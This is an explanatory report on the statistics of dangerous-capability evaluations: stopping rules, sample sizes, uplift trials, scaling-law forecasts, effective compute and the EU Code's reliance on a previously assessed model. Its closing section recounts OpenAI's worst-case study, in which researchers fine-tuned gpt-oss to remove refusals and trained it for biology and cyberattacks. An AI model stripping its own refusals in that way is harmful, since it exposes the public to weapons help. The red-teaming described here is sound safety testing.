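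Long tests are expensive when a single attempt can use millions of tokens. An easy way to reduce the expense is to stop as soon as the model exceeds the permitted number of successes, although this shortens the test only for models that exceed that number. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves, for vaccine side effects, that a test with this stopping rule is as powerful as one that always runs to the end.

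The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, can also stop early for models that pass. The developer chooses a second rate, p₁, which is low enough that it would want to clear the model. After each attempt, it calculates how much better p₁ explains the results so far than p₀ does. With p₀ at 5% and p₁ at 1%:

- each failure adds ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041, to a running total
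- each success subtracts ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.609.

The developer clears the model if the total reaches 2.94 and stops without clearing it if the total falls to −2.94. These limits keep both kinds of error to about 5%. A model that fails every attempt is cleared after 72 attempts, and each success raises the number of failures required by about 39. By Wald's approximations, testing a model with a true success rate of 1% takes roughly 110 attempts on average. A fixed-length test with similar error rates takes 181.

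Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this method to dangerous capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They also test whether the true rate is below p₀, and they derive exact tests for a fixed number of attempts and a sequential version. They find that the sequential version gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. For testing several capabilities at once, they provide the Bonferroni correction and the Simes correction, which is less strict but relies on assumptions about how the results are related.

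The saving depends heavily on p₁. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) criticises a proposal to use the SPRT for driver-assistance systems for choosing the alternative rate arbitrarily, even though this choice strongly affects how much testing is necessary. If Wren's developer chose a p₁ of 2.5% instead of 1%, a clean run would take 114 attempts instead of 72. The developer has to fix p₁ in advance, just like the number of permitted successes.

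### Published tests that are too small

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were underpowered. These evaluations included too few attempts to support a negative finding at the rates implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Kaur found a similar problem in well-known safety benchmarks. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench's 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT's 313. Even the largest set Kaur considered, with 2,100 questions, would miss such a model 12% of the time. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model is willing to answer, so they can't support an inability argument, but the arithmetic is the same for a test of capability.

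Safety benchmarks detect common failures much more reliably than rare ones. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of a clean run on AdvBench. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more pessimistic and states that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Both can be right, because a clean run puts a limit on how often a model succeeds in one particular test, while the Consensus also covers the worst a model could do, including on prompts nobody has tried.

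Kaur would also replace the conventional 5% standard with one based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is equally likely to be either. The evidence then has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to half as many, this takes 915 attempts without a harmful answer. If the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is again half that, it takes 92,097. For even rarer failures, Kaur thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

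### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The zero-success rule assumes independent attempts, but evaluators often run the same few tasks many times. If Wren fails one CTF challenge 299 times, its developer has learned a lot about Wren's ability to solve that challenge but very little about how it would do on others.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

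Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Suppose Wren fails 30 tasks ten times each, and ρ is 0.5. The 300 attempts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound on Wren's success rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Kaur warns that this use of the formula is only an approximation, although the direction of the correction is right. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test in which every attempt failed, because the results don't vary, so it has to take the figure from other models that solved some of the tasks.

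Developers don't always report enough for outsiders to make the correction. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate what share of prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

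If an expert red-teamer tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, they count statistically as one attempt because the prompts aren't independent. A second attempt would need a different tester who hasn't seen the first tester's notes.

Even if a model fails every task in a large and varied set, that puts no limit on its success rate on another set unless there is reason to think the two are related. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. They find that when the family covers several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of distance between the environments. A developer that wants to make a claim about cyberattacks in general should sample tasks from many kinds of software and attack, and spend less of its budget on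 repeating the same tasks.

Repeated attempts at each task still help show what a low average success rate means. A model with a 1% success rate might solve one task in a hundred every time and never solve the rest, or it might have a 1% chance on every task. An attacker with a single target can keep retrying with the second kind of model until it works, but retrying doesn't help with the first kind, which succeeds on the first attempt or not at all.

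### Where the threshold rate comes from

At a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). If attackers can easily retry and can tell when they have succeeded, p₀ has to be much lower than the chance of harm the developer is willing to accept.

Suppose an attacker can make k attempts, and the developer wants the chance of any success to stay below 5%. It needs a p₀ for which

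(1 − p₀)^k = 0.95

For 100 attempts, p₀ is about 0.05%, and showing that Wren is below it takes 5,841 attempts without a success. In general, the developer has to make about 58 attempts for every one the attacker can make. The developer could make that many for an attacker who has to spend weeks in a laboratory on each attempt, but not for one who can run an automated exploit ten thousand times overnight.

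The developer therefore has to derive p₀ from a threat model, not from statistics alone. The threat model describes the attacker, the harm, and how many attempts the attacker can make. A rate of 1% might be tolerable for minor fraud but far too high for the release of a pathogen.

Testing a model on an easier proxy task can reduce the number of attempts needed to a manageable level. A model that could carry out the real attack once in 2,000 attempts might solve a well-chosen proxy task 20% of the time, in which case 14 failed attempts at the proxy would be enough. But the developer has to justify the 20%. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability, on which evaluators can measure how often their procedure brings it out. Without one, they can't tell how much evidence a failed red-teaming campaign provides. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of capable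 models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

### When a trial finds no significant difference

A developer may also use a trial with volunteers to show that a model doesn't help people much. But a trial can fail to find a statistically significant difference between people with and without the model just because it was too small.

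*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, the largest public one of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

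The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the other group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access cutting the rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion from AI access, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

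Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. They also warned against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk.

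Hong and colleagues designed a *superiority* trial, which tests whether one group does better than the other. A developer that wants to show a lack of uplift needs an *equivalence* test. The developer chooses a margin, the largest effect it would consider harmless, and starts by assuming that the true effect is at least that large, rather than zero. It then has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. A full equivalence test has two one-sided tests, one for each direction, but a safety claim needs only the test for uplift, because a model that makes attackers less effective isn't a safety concern.

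The developer compares the confidence interval with the margin and rules out an effect larger than the margin if the whole interval is below it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI systems, uses a similar rule and calls a result inconclusive when the interval includes the threshold. By this rule, Hong and colleagues' main result would rule out a threefold increase in completion but be inconclusive about a twofold increase.

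A trial that could rule out a twofold increase would have to be much larger. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 2 · (1 − r)/r · (2.49 / ln M)²

where r is the completion rate without AI and M is the margin. The 2.49 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out an effect as large as the margin and an 80% chance of success if the model makes no difference at all. With r at 6.6% and M at 2, each group needs about 365 people, nearly five times as many as in the actual trial. With M at 1.5, each group needs more than 1,000. Tasks that more novices can finish would reduce these numbers, although such tasks may say less about the difficult parts of making a weapon.

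The choice of test also determines whether a poor trial helps the developer. In a superiority trial, having few participants or tasks that almost nobody can complete makes it easier for the developer to report no significant uplift. In an equivalence test, the same faults widen the confidence interval and make it harder for the developer to show that any uplift is smaller than a set margin. A regulator that places the burden of proof on developers should therefore ask for an equivalence test, with the margin fixed before the trial begins.

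## Inferring capability from compute and general benchmarks

Testing a model for a single dangerous capability can take hundreds of attempts or volunteers. A developer whose model seems unremarkable may prefer to predict the result from how models with similar training compute or ordinary benchmark scores usually do on the dangerous task. This is category-level evidence, and the EU already lets providers use such forecasts to contest a classification.

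### From compute to test scores

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to existing models, that relates performance to the compute used in training. The best-established ones predict loss, the model's error in predicting text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

L = c / C^γ + h

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and h is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. A developer can estimate c, γ and h from a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before training it.

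No safety threshold is set in units of loss, so the developer also has to predict a test score from loss or compute. This step is less reliable. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve to the scores, because they tend to stay near zero for small models, rise steeply over some range of compute, and level off near the maximum.

Compute isn't directly comparable between developers, since some get more ability out of each operation than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted capability from benchmarks instead. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying factors on which the models differ most, to the scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first factor, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, it increased linearly with the logarithm of compute.

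They then used only the weaker models to fit curves relating these factors to performance on harder tasks, and predicted how the stronger models would do. The predictions were accurate even for abilities that earlier researchers thought models acquired suddenly, such as unscrambling words. Predictions based on compute were much less accurate. In another test of the method, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same results as the full set of 47.

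In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of newer models from older ones and measured the errors. They used 38 models and six benchmarks.

| Predictor | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| General factor from other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating, from users' votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
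| Release date | 14.6 |

The two best predictors can be used only after a model exists to test or vote on. A developer that wants a forecast before training has to use compute or the planned release date, which give larger errors.

None of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous skill. A prediction also depends on how well evaluators elicited the abilities of the comparison models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a software engineering benchmark when Pimpale and colleagues ran it with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. If a developer fits its curve to scores from simple scaffolds, this difference alone could make its prediction far too low.

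### Skills that do not follow the trend

Average scores across many benchmarks are easier to predict than performance on any particular skill. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the other 28, as models improved at predicting text, scores fell, showed no clear trend, rose and fell, or stayed flat and then jumped.

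The jumps matter most for a below-threshold claim. If all the comparison models are on the flat part of the curve, a developer will predict that the next model will fail too. Ruan and colleagues argue that many apparent jumps are steep S-curves that look sudden because researchers had too few models. This is probably right for many tasks, but their method needs some models on the rising part of the curve. It can't show where the curve begins to rise for an ability that no tested model has.

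Lourie and colleagues also found that the pattern can depend on the details of the experiment. On one multiple-choice test of common sense, performance improved steadily in one study and rose and fell in another, although the two studies used some of the same training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a trend published for one test setup will hold for its own.

A developer claiming that its model falls below a threshold also needs to know the best that similar models can do, which may be well above the average. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used data from several thousand models to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. They then checked estimates fitted to earlier models against models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of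 newer models scoring below the estimate was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

The best math score among models with 13 billion parameters kept rising, from about 3% on a set of hard problems at the start of the data to about 94% by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, the best score at that size rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

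Whether compute limits a dangerous capability may therefore depend on which of these benchmarks the capability resembles. Recalling obscure facts about pathogens is more like MMLU-Pro, while finding flaws in software is probably more like mathematics. An estimated ceiling on a skill like finding software flaws could be badly out of date within a couple of years.

### Why a trend line is not enough

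Suppose Wren's developer wants to predict Wren's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, where a score of 55 out of 100 counts as dangerous. The developer has results for 12 other models, and a line fitted to those results gives Wren a predicted score of 40. The 12 models' scores typically fall about 6 points above or below the line, a distance called the *residual spread*.

The line alone shows only that Wren's predicted score of 40 is below the threshold of 55. If scores are normally distributed around the line with a standard deviation of 6, the threshold is 15/6 = 2.5 standard deviations above the prediction, and Wren has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding it.

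This is too optimistic, because the developer estimated both the line and the spread from only 12 models. A *prediction interval* allows for this. Its upper limit is

ŷ + t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

ŷ is the predicted score, s is the residual spread and n is the number of comparison models. x is the logarithm of Wren's compute, the xᵢ are the same figure for the comparison models, and x̄ is their average. The first term under the root accounts for Wren's scatter around the line, and the other two account for uncertainty about the line's height and slope. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve when there are few data points.

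If Wren's compute is about average for the group, its chance of exceeding the threshold is about 2%, three times the first estimate. The 95% upper limit is 51 and the 99% upper limit is 57, so the developer could support its claim at the 95% standard but not at the 99% standard.

| Assumption | Chance that Wren scores above 55 |
|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.6% |
| 12 comparison models | 2% |
| 12 models, with Wren's compute two standard deviations above their average | 3% |
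| 12 models so alike that they count as only four | 8% |

The last row is an extreme case, but models from the same family share data and training methods, so 12 of them may provide much less information than 12 unrelated ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, found that few records connect a system's compute to its capabilities, and that repeated observations depend heavily on a small number of sources.

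A residual spread of 6 points is also slightly smaller than the error Pimpale and colleagues got with their best predictor. If the spread is instead 10.2 points, their typical error when predicting from compute, even the normal curve gives a 7% chance.

All these figures are valid only if Wren is typical of the group. If its developer had trained it heavily on laboratory manuals, the scatter among models without that training would be a poor basis for predicting its score.

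### How compute loses its meaning

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted the relationship

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

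e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very rough. The three generations gave quite different values of k, and including statistical error, the yearly factor could be anything from 1 to 50. An older estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times, or about 2.5 times a year. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years earlier.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed three years later (FLOP) |
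|---|---|
| 1× (lowest estimate) | 10^25 |
| 2.5× (average for 2012–2023) | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 50× (highest estimate) | 8 × 10^19 |

Wren's 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU threshold. But if Wren's developer used current methods, training an equally capable model with the methods of three years ago would have taken about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming methods became 3 times as efficient each year, or 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming 6 times. Both figures are above even the American threshold. Researchers call this measure *effective compute*.

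The adjustment may be too large for small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain and could account for less than 100-fold at small scales. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. If they are right, small models have gained much less from a decade of better methods than the usual rates imply.

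However, they extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and measured only how well those models predicted text. The gains that Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics show that small models can improve greatly at particular skills.

Efficiency gains weaken claims about how a model compares with the frontier less than they weaken claims that it lacks a specific ability. Better methods help the most advanced models too, so a developer that uses the same methods as everyone else with a hundredth of the compute will probably still be well behind. But the compute needed for a given ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, keeps falling.

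Regulators could lower the compute threshold to keep up, but the threshold would soon cover a lot of ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with the compute that typical companies and universities need. The compute for a single academic experiment would be enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

### Ability that training compute leaves out

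Distillation gives a small model some of the benefit of a larger model's training, and the small model's own compute figure doesn't include that benefit. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. If Wren was trained on Heron's outputs, a prediction of its capability from its own compute would probably be too low.

*Reasoning models* work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute each time they run. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their late-2025 paper was a reasoning model. A forecast made just before these models appeared would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none triggers a duty based on the compute used at run time.

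A newer model can be more capable than an earlier one trained with more compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of average progress at the frontier.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by predicting from benchmark scores instead of compute, provided it lets the model reason at length during the benchmarks. If distillation made Wren unusually capable for its compute, its general scores should reflect this. They won't reflect capabilities a user could add later by fine-tuning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

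*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three positions among researchers: some support well-designed compute thresholds, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside more direct measures. Hooker takes the second view, calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

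### General capability as a first filter

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A company that adopts it treats its models as safe to develop and release, at least as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while all of these conditions hold:

- The models score below set levels on every one of a list of general benchmarks, which might cover knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests levels safely below the best models of early 2024.
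- They score far below those models and human experts on cheap tests in the areas of concern, such as laboratory protocols and finding software flaws.
- The company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the company has to test for the dangerous capabilities directly. METR leaves the scores blank for each company to fill in, but gives reference points. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57%.

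The company also fits scaling laws to forecast how much compute its models would need to exceed these levels, and shares the results with an outside auditor every three to six months. After the first full evaluation, it repeats the process whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, better methods alone would produce a fourfold increase in effective compute in about nine months.

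Microsoft also screens its models with general benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes its policy of testing for "leading indicators" such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft includes only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because strong models are hard to distinguish when they all score near the maximum.

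Such filters make sense because most models are far below the frontier. If a model's predicted score is 10 and the threshold is 55, the gap is more than four times the typical error of a prediction from compute. Testing every such model thoroughly would use scarce evaluators and money to confirm an expected result. A developer can also apply a compute-based filter before training ends, while it can still change its plans. A false alarm does little harm, because a model that fails the filter only has to take a fuller test.

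A filter based on general benchmarks works badly for specialised models. A model trained on genetic sequences might do terribly on a general knowledge test and still help to design a pathogen. Under METR's third condition, such models go on to further evaluation, but evaluating large biological models takes a lot of compute, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Less extreme specialisation is common. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding, and worse on a test involving images, than their overall capability predicted. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their benchmarks to three underlying factors, only the first rose clearly with compute. A developer could therefore build a model with average general scores and unusual skill at finding software flaws.

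*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using different predictors for different harms. Its formula for uplift, the amount a model helps someone cause harm, is a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

The benchmarks might include graduate-level exams for biology, and coding and exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks. This is a sensible idea, but researchers have to estimate the weights from studies of how much help people got from earlier models. Each study can take months and covers only a few models, so for now there are probably too few results to estimate more than one or two weights with any confidence.

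A filter with fixed levels also becomes less useful as models improve. METR's reference score for GPT-4o on a mathematics test is 76.6%, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best 13-billion-parameter models can now solve 94% of that test's hardest problems. A company that kept its levels at early 2024 would have to send many small models for full testing. Before raising the levels, it would need evidence that the newly exempted models were harmless, which general benchmarks can't provide.

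General scores are even weaker evidence of how a model will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and how safely it acted.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that high compute could put a model in a stricter regulatory tier, but low compute could not keep it out of one if benchmarks or tests for dangerous capabilities showed that it belonged there. This seems right for models near a threshold. Wren's predicted score of 40 is close enough to the threshold of 55 that its developer should run the laboratory test. The prediction has an error of 6 points or more, whereas the test would measure Wren directly.

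## Relying on a similar model that has already been assessed

Wren's developer can learn only a limited amount from a trend line through a dozen models, most of them built by other companies. It knows far more about Heron, which it trained and has already assessed in full, and it knows how the two models differ. If Heron's risks are acceptable and Wren is weaker in every way that matters, repeating the whole assessment seems wasteful.

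The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* lets developers rely on a similar model that has already been assessed, under conditions listed in Appendix 2. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Wren would be one if its developer had also generated 10 trillion private synthetic tokens for it, which would put the model at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The comparison would then reduce the developer's duties under the Code, but Wren would still be classed as a model with systemic risk. California's SB 1047 would have let a developer avoid most duties through such a comparison.

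### Which models can serve as a reference

A developer may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- It came onto the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or its developer has completed the chapter's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report.
- The developer relying on it has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
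- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a developer has enough insight into its own models. It assumes the same for any other model if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will therefore almost never qualify. A model with published weights could qualify only if the developer also has the other information needed.

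A model is "safe" here if its risks are acceptable, even if its capabilities are high. Heron might be able to write working exploits and still be a safe reference model, because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous requests. A developer that relies on Wren's similarity to Heron is arguing that Wren's risks are acceptable. The same argument can show that Wren is below a capability threshold only if Heron is below it too.

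The exception for older models is the weak point in these conditions. Nobody had assessed the models of early July 2025 under the finished chapter, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Some of those models were very capable, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had assumed, as a precaution, might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. Such a model could still serve as a reference if nobody had reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but its safeguards would then matter a great deal.

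### What the comparison has to establish

Once it has a reference, the developer may treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if:

- it has looked for new risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the model could cause this kind of harm
- the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light benchmark of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk
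- it knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The developer may ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. But it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

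The benchmarks are light in that they are quick to run, but the developer still has to run them under the part of the Code that governs full evaluations, which calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. So it can't test Wren with a crude prompt and compare the result with Heron's best score.

The comparison covers one risk at a time. Under the Code, every developer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Wren could qualify for biology but not for cyberattacks. The comparison also covers only one version of each model. If the developer assessed Heron without web access and later gives Wren a browser, it can't assume that the earlier finding applies to the new version.

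METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, makes the third condition somewhat stricter by adding differences in architecture and deployment. Including deployment is useful because a model can become riskier without any change to its weights, for example when its developer connects it to new tools.

None of this quantifies "minor", "material" or "negligible". The European Commission's overview of the Code doesn't define them either, but it describes a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce would be an obvious place to agree on a figure. For now, the purpose of the clause is clearer than its limits. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains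 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and protects the other two in a similar way, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

### Which duties remain

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
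| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the model's report | Not required |
| Identifying risks and deciding whether they are acceptable | Still required |
| Report to the AI Office before release | Still required, with a justification of the comparison |
| Security, monitoring and incident reporting | Still required |

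The six-month update applies only to a developer's most capable models on the market, so a smaller model in the same family would often be exempt anyway. The loss of external evaluation matters much more, because the finding about Wren then rests on quick tests that the developer ran itself and does not have to publish, even in summary.

The AI Office can still check the comparison. The developer has to explain in its report how Heron and Wren meet each condition, and may put both models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the other. It must also revisit Wren's report if a serious incident or near miss involving Heron materially undermines the case that Wren's risks are acceptable. But the AI Office has few staff, and outside researchers might spot a mistake it misses. Publishing the two models' scores side by side would be a very small burden on the developer.

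The exemption frees scarce evaluators to assess a company's strongest models, which is a good reason for it as long as the models are ranked correctly.

### Wren compared with Heron

Suppose the developer runs its light benchmarks and gets these results. The laboratory test is the one on which 55 counts as dangerous.

| Benchmark | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 70 | 62 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 48 | 41 |
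| Finding software flaws | 15 | 15 |

Wren scores well below Heron on both relevant biology benchmarks. If its training data and safeguards are about the same as Heron's, the developer has little reason to expect a new kind of biological risk.

For cyberattacks the two models are tied, and the Code allows a tie. But a tie in a small test is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. If each model attempts 200 separate tasks and solves 15% of them, the one-sided 95% limit on the difference is about 6 points, so Wren's true success rate could plausibly be several points higher than Heron's. The number of tasks needed to rule out an increase of m, when both models score r, is roughly

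n ≈ 2 · r(1 − r) · (1.645 / m)²

With r at 15% and m at 2 points, the developer needs about 1,700 tasks. It needs fewer if both models attempt the same tasks and tend to succeed on the same ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 860. Running too few tasks makes the developer's own claim harder to support, as in an equivalence test.

If the developer trained Wren on much more code than Heron, it would also have to report that. This is a known difference in how the models gained their capabilities, and tied scores on one quick test are a poor reason to call it immaterial. The sensible course would be to rely on Heron's assessment for biology and run the full cyberattack evaluation on Wren.

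### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in August 2025, when it released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI could not withdraw the weights later, so *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model.

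The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero and preserved the model's general ability. They then trained it separately for biology and for cyberattacks.

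For the biology training, gpt-oss had a web browser and a mix of public and internal datasets. One dataset contained laboratory protocols with errors that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cyberattacks, gpt-oss practised on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in a terminal with standard hacking tools. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

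The comparison model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | 1 point higher |
| Three other internal biology tests | Lower |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average |
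| Professional-level CTF challenges | Lower |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% |

Further attempts to raise the cyber scores, including supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several next steps, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this fine-tuning.

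The design is cautious because the researchers trained gpt-oss hard for the tests and did not do the same for o3, although they did use a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. If gpt-oss still scores lower, it is probably the weaker model. A lower score would be less convincing if they had put equal effort into both models, because a little more work on gpt-oss might have closed the gap.

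However, the conclusion depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly, and in biology there was little room for error. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If o3 was only just below that level, a model about as good was too, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scores are uncertain by several points. They trained on fairly little data, used simple scaffolds, and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, although an attacker with enough compute could try to add them back.

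The cyber result is better supported because it barely depends on o3. Four of the five simulated networks were easy, and Wallace and colleagues expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all five. gpt-oss solved none of them after targeted training, so it lacks skills it would need for a real attack. This inability argument is about gpt-oss itself and would hold even if OpenAI had misjudged o3.

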